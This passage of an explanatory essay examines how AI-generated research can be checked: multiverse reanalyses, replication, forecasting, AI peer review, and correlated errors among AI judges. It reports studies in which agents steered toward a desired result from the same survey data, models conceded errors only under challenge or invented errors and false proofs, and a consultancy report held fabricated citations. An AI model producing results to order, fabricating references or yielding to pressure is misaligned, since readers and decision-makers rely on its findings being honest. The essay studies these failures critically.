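Gao and Xiao (2026) then applied the method to a whole literature in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*. They chose papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as a rule change, that affect some firms or investors and not others, as a deliberate experiment would. In one, American regulators relaxed the rules on short selling for a subset of stocks. Researchers have collectively used that pilot to study many outcomes, so some of their findings may have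 arisen by chance.

For each paper, agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 identified one main claim, rebuilt the data and tried to reproduce the published estimate. An agent then listed the choices behind the estimate. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options in total, far too many to test every combination.

A separate agent, the choice auditor, rated 52 per cent of the options valid, 27 per cent questionable and 21 per cent invalid. For example, controlling for something that the rule change affected would be invalid because it can hide part of the effect. The auditor then picked the four to eight choices that seemed most consequential and combined their valid and questionable options into a grid, with a median of 192 specifications. It also fixed the method for calculating statistical uncertainty. The agents that prepared the data could not relate outcomes to the rule change,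 and no agent could read published critiques of the paper it was analysing.

A specification supported the claim if its estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. On average, 25 per cent of a paper's specifications supported the claim, and for nearly a quarter of the claims none did. An average of 68 per cent of estimates had the published sign.

The share of specifications that meet the criterion is best read as a measure of how much a claim depends on its author's choices. It does not mean that three quarters of the claims are false. With no effect, about 5 per cent of specifications would meet the criterion by chance, because it requires a one-in-twenty result in a given direction. The 16 papers in the sample that had reported no effect averaged 7 per cent. A true effect that the data could detect only a quarter of the time would average about 25 per cent. But published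 false claims should also average more than 5 per cent, because journals favour samples in which chance produced a significant result, and most specifications reuse the same sample.

Some of the weakness may also come from the agents' reconstructions. The agents reproduced 128 of 305 main estimates (42 per cent), counting a reproduction only if it matched the published sign, was significant and came reasonably close in size. They reproduced 15 of the 18 claims (83 per cent) for which they had found the authors' data or code, and 39 per cent of the rest. When they failed, their sample usually differed in size from the published one. Serious problems also remained unresolved after audits in 69 papers. Support averaged 41 per cent for claims the agents had reproduced and 14 per cent for the others, so 41 per cent is probably the fairer figure.

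Gao and Xiao also looked at what happens as the analysis differs more from the original authors' version. These figures cover reproduced claims for which they could identify that version.

| Specification | Share that supports the claim |
|---|---|
| The paper's own, with the auditor's method for uncertainty | 81% |
| One choice changed | 64% |
| Three or more choices changed | 47% |

Authors would produce this decline if they searched for a significant result, or if they chose well and the alternatives measure the outcome with more noise. Journals could also cause it without any search by authors, by accepting only papers whose one specification happened to give a strong result. The table doesn't show which of these explanations apply, but under each of them the published estimate gives too little idea of how well the claim holds up under other reasonable choices. The papers often don't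 help, since authors said nothing about 42 per cent of the choices that an agent judged most threatening to their claims.

### Who decides what is defensible

The results of a multiverse analysis depend on which analyses are on its list. Sekeres points out that the list can be too narrow and omit a choice that would overturn the result, or so broad that some specifications test a different claim. An author who writes the list after seeing the results can also manipulate it. Statistical methods for dealing with these problems are limited so far. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, finds no standard procedure for measuring what can be learned from such checks, and proposes a measure of how far their results are from the main result.

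In the finance study, AI models drew up the list and sometimes excluded the authors' own options. When Gao and Xiao restored the authors' options that the auditor had excluded, average support in the papers concerned rose only from 23 to 26 per cent. This suggests that the exclusions mattered little, but the test cannot reveal options that both the authors and the agents missed, and agents from one model family may well miss the same ones.

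Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to using robustness or preregistration as a test that papers must pass, because the theory linking these practices to true conclusions is contested or incomplete. A fabricated citation, by contrast, is a clear fault. Gao and Xiao likewise warn that if referees expect a result to pass every check, authors may report only the checks it passes. Only 12 of the 306 claims of an effect held in every specification.

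The more basic objection is that all the specifications may share a false premise. In the training scheme example, suppose an agent lists 192 specifications, half of which compare later earnings with the year before entry and half with the year before that. The first baseline always gives a gain, and the second never does. The support is 50 per cent, which is useless as a verdict on the scheme, but the split gives an economist a reason to find out why earnings fell just before people entered.

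Gao and Xiao defend the method on the grounds that agents list and run the analyses, while people decide what it means when a result depends on a choice. In 16 per cent of the finance claims, a single choice decided the result, meaning that at least half of the specifications supported the claim under one option and no more than a tenth did under another. A referee could focus on that one instead of reading through 26 choices.

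This helps only if the specifications disagree. If the file on the training scheme had contained earnings for only one year before entry, all 192 specifications would have used that year as the baseline and shown a gain. They also would not have indicated that the minister wanted people in work. Gao and Xiao's rules would have left an analysis of employment out of the share, because it changes what the estimate measures.

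## The case for testing conclusions against new evidence, and the difficulty of strategy

If the file on the training scheme covers only one year before entry, reanalysing it will never show whether the scheme works. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that most empirical claims have a similar problem. More analysis of the same data produces more explanations that fit, and only new evidence that could have refuted a claim narrows them down. That evidence can come from an experiment, a replication, or a prediction recorded in advance and scored once the outcome is known.

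### Experiments that could refute a claim

An adversarial experiment should give one result if a claim is true and another if it is false. In the training example, the table could not show whether the trainees' fall in earnings was temporary or lasting, but a lottery for places could. A year later, applicants who lose the draw should earn about 20,000 if the fall was temporary, but still about 16,000 if it was lasting and the scheme works.

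Fa and Culjak use this point to explain why AI agents' success at programming may not carry over to science. A coding agent can check each version of a program against a specification and a set of tests. Wrong versions fail, so repeated attempts tend to converge on a program that works. An agent that analyses a dataset also gets quick feedback, such as whether a coefficient is significant, but this feedback depends on the agent's own choices and on the same data each time. The contrast slightly overstates how reliable software tests are, since a program can pass every test and still not do what the customer wanted.

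Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018 to show how easily an agent can produce a desired result. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to make defensible choices. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre (95 per cent confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second found essentially no correlation.

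The two agents reached conflicting verdicts, although their estimates hardly conflict. The second agent reported its result per single nanomole. On the first agent's scale, its interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to confirm or exclude such a small effect. Neither analysis could show whether vitamin D affects depression, because depressed people may spend less time in the sun, which would lower their vitamin D. A trial that gave vitamin D to randomly chosen people could show whether it has an effect.

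Fa and Culjak want readers to treat non-experimental results from agents as hypotheses until experiments support them. In the meantime, they want every paper reporting such results to include its authors' best attempt to refute them. When an agent can run the analyses, having it attempt a refutation takes little extra work, so authors have little excuse for leaving this out. Journals could require runnable code and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to break the main claim.

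Fa and Culjak's own objection to POPPER also applies to this interim proposal. POPPER is a system that runs a series of refutation tests while limiting false positives, but it uses only existing databases, and a reviewer's agent would usually be reanalysing existing data too. Fa and Culjak expect agents to overcome this limitation once they control automated laboratories. That is plausible for parts of biology, but economists cannot test the effects of a currency depreciation in a laboratory.

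### How often human findings replicate

Even a good experiment can mislead by chance, so researchers repeat it. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The researchers either collected new data or found existing data that the original studies had not used. Other researchers reviewed the plans in advance, and most samples were large enough to detect an effect of the published size almost every time.

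About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, with a new result that was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. Another 40 per cent showed no significant effect, and about 10 per cent showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two variables have in common, so the typical share fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent. Economics had the lowest success rate, at 42.5 per cent of 24 papers, but the differences between disciplines could easily be due to chance.

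The overall rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across 13 criteria for success. The highest figure came from pooling the new data with the original data, so each original result was tested partly against its own evidence. Some decline was to be expected because the team selected only positive results, and chance will have inflated some of those.

These figures provide a baseline for AI research. Dismissing AI-generated studies because half of them fail to replicate would mean dismissing much of the human literature too. A fair comparison would draw claims at random from both and apply the same criterion to each.

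Tyner and colleagues warn that a single replication does not settle a claim either way. A replication may fail because of a change that seemed unimportant. For example, a team repeating a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as its example must decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. A successful replication may repeat the original mistake, as it would in the training study with the dip. To test a suspected premise error, the replication has to change the feature that the error depends on, which in the training study is how people enter the scheme.

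### Predicting results before they are known

A forecast can be tested once somebody else's study reports its results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the preregistrations and analysis plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The results appeared after each model's reported knowledge cutoff, and the models had no internet access. The models predicted the size of each effect, which Vivalt then expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how much the outcome normally varies.

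The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Vivalt compared the model with two simple rules. The first always predicts no effect, and the second predicts the average effect in the other papers. The last column shows the error after removing the part that comes from sampling noise in the studies, which was possible for 538 of the forecasts.

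| Forecast | Mean squared error | After removing sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The square roots of the figures in the middle column give the typical size of a miss. Always predicting zero typically misses by 0.20 standard deviations, which is also the typical size of the effects, while Astra typically misses by 0.15. Astra's predictions clearly contain some information about the results, but its errors are still large compared with the effects.

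The models estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time. For the sixth, the older GPT-5.1, the figure was 65 per cent. This is encouraging because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found their error checker's confidence scores too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip.

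However, Vivalt's main analysis covers only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions from the plans. Most of the others did not match a single reported result, and many of the rest could not be standardised or differed too much from what the paper had measured. Studies with detailed plans may also be easier to predict. Vivalt cannot completely rule out that some results had leaked into the training data. However, the models still beat the average-effect rule when she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had predicted best.

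A forecast could help a reader decide which AI-generated studies to examine first. If a well-calibrated model predicts that a training scheme will raise earnings by between 0 and 1,000, a reported gain of 4,000 deserves a closer look. But this check would flag a genuine discovery as readily as a mistake. Vivalt suggests concentrating new research where the forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a policy.

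### Delay, cost and people who react

New evidence is slow to arrive. The New York Times (2026) reports that the programme behind the replication study began in 2019 and grew to include 865 researchers, who worked on several questions about research credibility. The replication results came out in April 2026, when some of the original papers were about 17 years old. A government that must decide on a training scheme this year cannot wait years for new evidence.

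Replication also takes a lot of time and money. Of the 1,500 eligible papers, the teams started replicating 198 and finished 164, or 11 per cent of those eligible. Tyner and colleagues report that the choice of papers depended mainly on what was feasible given time and cost. AI agents can produce a thousand papers in a few months, so the share that anyone can test this way will probably shrink.

When an event happens only once, researchers can't rerun it under different conditions, but they can test what else should be true if their explanation is right. For example, if Egypt's 2016 currency depreciation hurt manufacturers by making imported parts more expensive, those that imported the most parts should have suffered the most. An analyst can make this prediction before looking at the relevant data, and if it holds, the explanation becomes more credible, though not proven.

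People may also change their behaviour because of the research. Political scientists noticed that democracies rarely fight each other, and American presidents then cited the pattern to support their foreign policies. The finding may therefore have influenced the events recorded in later data on war and peace. In business the reaction can be quick and deliberate, because a competitor who learns of a plan has a reason to spoil it.

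### Taking a strategic recommendation apart

All these difficulties arise in strategy. In an invented example, an AI research agent advises a company to enter a new market. It expects 10,000 sales in the first year at a price of 100, with a unit cost of 60 and a fixed cost of 250,000:

10,000 × (100 − 60) − 250,000 = 150,000

But an established rival may respond by cutting its own price and forcing the company to sell at 70:

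10,000 × (70 − 60) − 250,000 = −150,000

The arithmetic is right in both cases. The company breaks even at a price of 85, so the recommendation depends on a price that the rival partly controls. If *p* is the probability of the price cut, the expected profit is:

150,000 × (1 − *p*) − 150,000 × *p* = 150,000 − 300,000*p*

This is positive when *p* is below 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, the expected profit is 60,000. A large company might accept that gamble, but a small one might reasonably refuse it if losing 150,000 would bankrupt it.

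Splitting the recommendation into four parts shows which of them the company can test before it commits.

| Part | In the example | What the company can test early |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Profit this year, or a base for later products? | Nothing, because the owners have to choose |
| Causal beliefs | 10,000 people will buy at 100, and each unit costs 60 | Most of it, through advance orders, a trial in one town and suppliers' quotes |
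| Rivals' responses | The rival will keep its price | Some of it, from the rival's costs, its spare capacity and how it treated earlier entrants |
| Attitude to risk | A 30 per cent chance of losing 150,000 is acceptable | Whether the company could survive the loss, but not whether it should take the chance |

A trial in one town could reveal that the sales forecast is far too high. At a price of 100, the company needs 6,250 sales to break even. But even if the trial makes the company confident about demand, it would reveal little about the rival's response, which decides whether the company makes money. The rival may ignore a trial in one town and then react fiercely to a national launch. The trial could also give the rival an early warning.

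The same numbers limit what the company should pay to learn the rival's decision. If it knew this in advance, it would enter only when the price was going to hold, for an expected profit of 0.7 × 150,000 = 105,000. That is 45,000 more than it expects if it enters without knowing, so a study of the rival is worth at most 45,000, and less if the study is unreliable.

The company could also make entry easier to reverse, which would make the launch an affordable test of the rival's response. Suppose the company leases its equipment, so that it can leave after a price cut and lose only 50,000. If leasing costs no more than buying, the expected profit rises from 60,000 to 90,000.

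### How AI strategic advice has performed

Studies of AI strategic advice have mostly measured whether it is consistent and whether experts agree with it. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and human experts ranked two sets of business models, 60 generated by AI and 60 from a competition. Single evaluations by the language models were often inconsistent or biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations across language models, prompts and assigned roles tended to resemble the experts'.

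Combining evaluations removes random variation but leaves any bias the models share. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, found several such biases when they asked seven leading models to choose between opposing strategies, 50 times each. The models overwhelmingly chose a distinctive product over a low-cost one, using AI to help workers over using it to replace them, and long-term over short-term performance.

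Romasanta and colleagues then tried to shift ChatGPT's preferences in more than 15,000 trials with different prompts. No prompt changed its preference for distinctive products or for helping workers much. Its answers on the other five choices changed, but largely because the researchers had swapped the order of the options. In another 15,000 trials, details about the company shifted the share of favoured answers by an average of only 11 per cent. When ChatGPT did not have to choose, it often recommended both strategies, even where they require conflicting capabilities.

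Fortune (2026) reported that the models gave fashionable answers instead of the ones that best fitted the scenario. However, the article by Romasanta and colleagues has no independent measure of which answer was best. If distinctive products were the better choice for most of the companies described, a model that usually recommended them would be right more often than one that split its answers evenly. Context had only a small effect on the answers, which is more worrying because a construction company and a technology start-up should often get different advice. The order of the options also affected the answers, which is plainly a fault because order has nothing to do with merit.

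In the market-entry example, a preference for distinctive products could lead an agent to assume that customers will keep paying 100 after the rival cuts its price.

Agreement with experts is also poor evidence of a model's accuracy, because the model and the experts may share a bias. To avoid this problem, the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared language models' predictions with real outcomes. It used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. The models read anonymous summaries of every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more. The researchers publicly archived the predictions before the outcomes were known.

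| Forecaster | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 79% |
| Best of three investors with MBA training | 67% |
| Combined ranking from 346 managers | 56% |
| Guessing | 50% |

With only 30 projects, the gap between the best model and the best investor could be chance (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, so a user choosing one in advance could not have expected a score as high. But several other models did nearly as well, so the models' lead over the managers does not depend on Gemini. Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI group despite strong results on general benchmarks, which suggests that those benchmarks predict this skill poorly.

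The tournament is good evidence about one of the four parts of a strategic recommendation, the causal beliefs about what attracts money. No competitor changed its prices in response to the forecasts, and raising money is not the same as making a profit. Csaszar and colleagues also describe the sceptics' argument that an original strategy depends on a theory about a future about which there is little data. Predicting the success of 30 campaigns in a familiar format does not test that argument.

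### The Deloitte report

Consulting reports can also contain errors that can be found without new evidence. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), by the consulting firm Deloitte, examines the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss obligations such as job appointments. It compares the system's operation with policy, business rules and IT, and recommends improvements.

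Paoli (2025) reported that Deloitte would refund part of its $290,000 fee for a report because it contained apparently AI-generated errors. These included references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released correspondence that includes a media enquiry passing on a welfare academic's concerns about the errors. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department in a letter that October. The department had already published a replacement report, which it corrected again in February 2026.

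Neither the original errors nor the removal of the invented references shows whether the recommendations were good. To find out, the department could have people review random samples of penalties from before and after the changes and compare how many were wrong.

### Why one outcome says little about the reasoning

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about an adviser. If the chance of a price cut is 30 per cent, entering the market is a sound bet for a company that can afford the loss, but the company still loses 150,000 three times in ten. If the chance is 70 per cent, entry is a bad bet with an expected loss of 60,000, but the company still earns 150,000 three times in ten. A board that judges the advice by one year's accounts will sometimes dismiss a good adviser or keep a bad one.

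Outcomes reveal an adviser's quality slowly. Suppose half of all advisers are careful and 70 per cent of their recommendations succeed, while the other half are careless and 50 per cent of theirs succeed. After one success, the probability that an adviser is careful rises only from 50 to 58 per cent. It reaches 69 per cent after seven successes in ten, and exceeds 99.9 per cent after 70 in 100. But few companies enter even ten markets, and by then a newer model will probably have replaced the one that gave the early advice. The company also never learns what would have happened in the markets it stayed out of.

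A company can learn faster by having the agent record separate forecasts of sales, unit cost and the rival's response. A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose one agent gives a 30 per cent chance that the rival will cut its price and another gives 5 per cent. If the rival keeps its price, they score 0.09 and 0.0025, so the overconfident agent looks better. If rivals in such cases cut their prices 30 per cent of the time, the average scores are 0.21 and 0.27, so the more cautious agent does better over many forecasts.

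Separate forecasts can also show when an agent was right by luck. If the rival forced the price down to 92 but sales reached 12,500, the company would earn the 150,000 the agent predicted, even though the agent was wrong about both the price and the sales.

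## Can a wrong premise be found in a finished paper?

Gathering new evidence takes time, so most readers of an AI-generated study have only the paper to go on. Supporters of automated checking can point to checkers that now find 99 per cent of the errors in one benchmark, and they expect wrong premises to become detectable in the same way. Supporters of human judgement reply that a paper may not show a problem its author never considered. If the agent in the training example never looked at earnings two years before entry, its paper will not mention the dip.

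A reader can still find such a premise by noticing that something is missing or by knowing a fact that the paper gets wrong, as with the Ottoman election that never took place. Checkers have had trouble noticing missing material.

### Errors made by deleting text

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers (nine general models in various settings and two commercial tools). His first set of errors was so basic that the models found them at once. To make the test harder, he had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

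The best reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the eleven reviewers found 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration and the statement that the paper reported all its measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers measured many outcomes and reported only the favourable ones, but no reviewer asked about this.

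Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the reviewers that made more comments tended to find more errors. He also used a model to match comments to errors and only spot-checked the matches. The deletions were a fairly easy test of noticing omissions, because each deleted passage was something a good psychology paper normally contains, whereas a premise nobody thought about may leave no such gap.

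Many checkers also miss errors of interpretation. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one error inserted into a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system found 27 per cent of the errors, and the ones it commonly missed included reversed cause and effect. That system ran on a small model, so larger models might do considerably better.

### Four published theory papers with known errors

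In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) asked AI models to check four published papers, each containing an error he had helped identify or correct. He uploaded each paper, asked about its key result, and then challenged the model's answer, steering it towards the error where necessary. The main models were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. For the last paper, he replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro because Flash had disappointed him.

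The easiest error to follow is in a 1992 paper by Kocherlakota on bubbles and limits on debt. Part of a proof relied on the plausible but false assumption that a quantity that never settles at one value over time must keep making jumps larger than some fixed size. The function sin(√*t*), where *t* is the date, never settles because it keeps swinging between −1 and 1, but the swings become slower. Around date 100 it changes by at most about 0.05 from one date to the next, and around date 10,000 by at most 0.005. Whatever minimum jump the proof assumes, the changes eventually become smaller. Kocherlakota's conclusion was nevertheless true, and he and Toda published a valid proof in 2023.

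| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Called the proof sound and gave way only when shown the published correction | Called the result correct, then admitted a gap after several challenges | Called the result correct but the proof not fully rigorous, then accepted the error after one pointed question |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Called the proof sound, then admitted the error when challenged | Called the proof essentially correct, then gave counterexamples when challenged | Found the error at once and supplied a valid proof |
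| Miao and Wang (2018) | Gave the wrong answer until Toda pointed out a contradiction | Gave the right answer at once | Gave the right answer at once |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Called the proof rigorous, then admitted a gap when challenged | Called the proof correct, then admitted a gap when challenged | Found the main gaps at once |

Toda writes in his abstract that no model found a true error without substantial human guidance. This is accurate for the Tirole paper, but by his own account, ChatGPT Pro found Kocherlakota's error from the first prompt. That prompt did name the proposition to check, a hint that the reader of an unfamiliar paper does not have.

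The Tirole paper was the hardest case. It has more than 2,000 citations, and its error went unnoticed for about 40 years. The proof concludes that the interest rate must approach a certain level, but it does not rule out the rate rising without limit as the economy's capital shrinks toward zero. ChatGPT Pro's first reply called the result correct. It reported a missing argument in a different step of the proof and described the faulty part as essentially correct. When Toda asked why one step followed from another, ChatGPT Pro identified the problem, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Toda also paid $50 for a report from the checking service Refine. The report raised only minor points, but Refine's chat function later acknowledged the error and sketched a counterexample.

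The error in Miao and Wang's paper is the closest to a premise error, because it concerns the meaning of a word. Economists usually define a bubble as the part of an asset's price that exceeds the present value of its future dividends. Suppose a share costs 100, and a theory divides this into 70 for the firm's machinery and 30 for a "bubble". If the future dividends are worth 100 today, there is no bubble in the usual sense, even if the algebra is correct. Miao and Wang divided the share price in their model in a similar way. Hirano and Toda later proved that the model has no bubble under the standard definition, and Miao and Wang published a reply.

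Claude and ChatGPT Pro both answered this question correctly on the first attempt, but Toda's prompt had given them the standard definition and asked whether the model produced bubbles under it. He had already identified the doubtful premise, so the AI systems only had to test it. A reader who asked only whether the algebra was right might have been told, correctly, that it was.

The models may also have found some of the errors from memory. Corrections or critiques of three of the papers had been public for between one and six years, so they may have been in the training data. Toda tried hardest to prevent this with Tirole's paper. He ran the ChatGPT Pro test in May 2026, the month the correction was published, with web search and the model's memory of past chats switched off. A working version of the correction had been online since July 2025, but the model's counterexample differed from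 the published one, which suggests that it did not simply recall the answer. Every model at first endorsed the result in Tirole's paper, which had the newest correction. This may be because memory helped with the other papers or because Tirole's error was harder to see, but four papers are too few to tell.

All four papers had errors, so the experiment also cannot show how often the models would object to a sound proof. A model that concedes when an expert challenges it may also concede when the expert is wrong. At least some models often report errors that do not exist. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three openly available models read articles from eight journals and claimed that most contained "clear errors". The share depended much more on the model than on the journal. Models can also accept false claims. *Theorist Toolbox* cites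 a benchmark of false theorems on which the strongest model offered a "proof" about 29 per cent of the time.

Toda concludes that a competent person with a frontier model would probably outperform a typical referee. That may be a low standard. Ten referees and advisers at four journals assessed his joint paper with Stachurski, and he believes none of them read the proof. But Toda knew where every error was, so his experiment does not test how well a person without that knowledge would guide the model.

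### Correct derivations in the wrong game

In 2025 the economist Gans ran a year-long experiment in which he worked through a list of paper ideas with AI, as fast as he could and without discussing the drafts with colleagues. He expected mathematical mistakes, so he checked the derivations carefully. The mistakes he missed were in the information sets (what each participant in a model knows when making a choice) and in how he had applied equilibrium concepts. In some papers he claimed an equilibrium outcome that he later considered incomplete.

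Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, so its average value is 50. If the seller knows no more than the buyer, 50 is a fair price. If the seller knows which kind of car it is, the owners of good cars will refuse to sell at 50, and a buyer who pays that price will get a worthless one. The average is correct either way, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will not notice if the author has made the wrong assumption about what the seller knows.

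Gans used to work back and forth between the mathematics and his intuition about the equilibrium. AI made it easy to produce more general and complicated mathematics, and his intuition could no longer keep up. He found that having different models check each other's work helped but was not enough.

Journal referees caught these mistakes. Usually only one referee on a paper noticed, but Gans says there was always one. This is evidence that an informed reader can find a wrong premise in a finished paper. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Gans would not know about a mistake that every referee missed. His account is also one person's recollection of models that are now out of date.

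He reports another drawback of working fast. When a project is hard, a researcher has to keep deciding whether it is worth continuing. With AI, he faced fewer of those decisions and finished papers on topics such as waiting at the airport and leaving a theatre. He recognised that they were of modest importance only when referees pointed it out. He now sets every paper aside for at least a month before submitting it.

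### Are the ideas of AI papers worse?

Two studies of the Zurich collection of AI-written policy papers offer evidence on whether an agent's weakness is in what it chooses to study or in how it carries out the study. In the project's own tournament, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, compares papers in pairs. Published human papers win about 83 per cent of their matches against AI papers.

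In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of this gap comes from ideas and how much from execution, using 912 AI papers and 41 human papers from two leading economics journals. A model isolated each paper's idea by reducing the abstract and introduction to a paragraph of 120 to 150 words that left out the results. Two other models, trained on where past papers had been published, then estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored the execution of the full paper out of 5 on six criteria.

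| | AI papers | Human papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an exceptional idea | 16.5% | 47.1% | 2.23 |
| Execution, overall | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |
| Execution: explaining why an effect arises and where else it would hold | 3.32 | 4.20 | 1.43 |
| Execution: robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 | 0.08 |

Li attributes 71 per cent of the quality gap to ideas and 29 per cent to execution. These percentages are each gap's share of the two gaps added together:

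2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) = 0.71

In Li's figures, a paper's place in the tournament correlates more strongly with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22), so better ideas would not necessarily close 71 per cent of the gap in the tournament.

The idea score also favours the human papers, because the two rating models learned to recognise ideas that prestigious journals publish, and all 41 human papers came from such journals. A fairer comparison would include human papers that those journals had rejected. The share of papers that rely on difference-in-differences (the method in the training example) is more solid evidence of narrowness, because it does not depend on anyone's taste. That share is 74 per cent for the AI papers and 24 per cent for the human papers.

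The 71 per cent figure also does not measure premise errors. The short summary names the identification strategy but gives no evidence for it, so the training study with the dip would look as good as a sound study of the same scheme. A study of an election that never took place might also score well as an idea.

Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, asked whether AI agents do better on topics that many economists have already written about. He compared the abstracts in the collection with about 1.7 million economics abstracts, and measured how crowded a paper's literature was by how similar the paper was to its 100 nearest neighbours. For AI papers, a one standard deviation increase in crowding was associated with a tournament rating 45 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 83). On the usual scale for such ratings, 45 points gives a paper about a 56 per cent chance of beating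 an otherwise equal opponent. This difference is small compared with the 480-point gap between the average human paper and the average AI paper.

Zampa found no clear pattern for the human papers. The estimate was 11 points, but with only 41 papers the interval runs from −34 to 56, which includes the estimate for AI papers. The data therefore do not establish that crowding helps AI more than it helps people.

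AI judges did all the grading in both studies, and neither study compared their grades with human economists' grades. If Gemini is biased toward familiar topics, it will score papers in crowded literatures higher even when they are no better. Its training data may also have included earlier versions of the human papers. Most importantly, nobody tested whether the judges detect false premises. If they miss them, the errors don't affect the scores, and we cannot learn from the studies whether AI papers contain more false premises than human papers do.

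Human experts rated the runs in the experiment with human gates and found the most failures on the little-known Liaoning registers, which gives Zampa's explanation some independent support. If agents are weaker on topics with little published research, automated checkers built on similar models may be weaker there too, in which case premise errors would be most common where checkers are least able to find them.

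### What agreement among checkers is worth

One answer is to use several checkers and trust a paper that all of them pass. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models often made the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation:

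*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges' votes were worth about two independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with well over 99.9 per cent for independent judges of the same quality. The majority vote was no more accurate than the best single judge.

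Better models have not removed the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If two independent judges each erred on 8 per cent of items, both would err on about 0.6 per cent. At 7.7 times that rate, both would err on about 5 per cent, so each would share more than half of its errors with the other.

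Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models, so adding diverse judges is useful only if they are also good enough.

Both experiments used short items with agreed answers, and Kohli's included many on which people disagreed, so the exact figures may not carry over to research papers, but Litvak's results suggest that the problem does. If his eleven reviewers had missed errors independently, at the rates he measured, about 1 error in 6,500 would have been missed by all of them. The actual figure was 7 in 100. Some of the eleven were versions of the same model, but the deletions also seem to have been hard for every kind of reviewer.

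A second checker is still useful, because when it reports a specific error, a person can confirm it in the paper even if ten other checkers missed it. Pooling the checkers' reports therefore raised Litvak's total from 71 to 93. But checkers can share mistakes, so we can't conclude that a paper is sound just from the fact that none of them reported an error.

*Theorist Toolbox* contains an example of each. Two AI runs without access to each other's work derived the same formula for a problem about university grades. *Theorist Toolbox* treats this as a reason for more confidence, but acknowledges that the runs were not independent because both used Claude Opus 4.8. In another run, the verifier, a model from OpenAI, refuted three of Claude's plausible claims, including one that Claude had stated as true in every case when it was true on average. The run that produced the most polished paper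 had no outside check. *Theorist Toolbox* labels its own mathematics as unverified, so these episodes illustrate what can happen but not how often it happens.

### A test that could settle the disagreement

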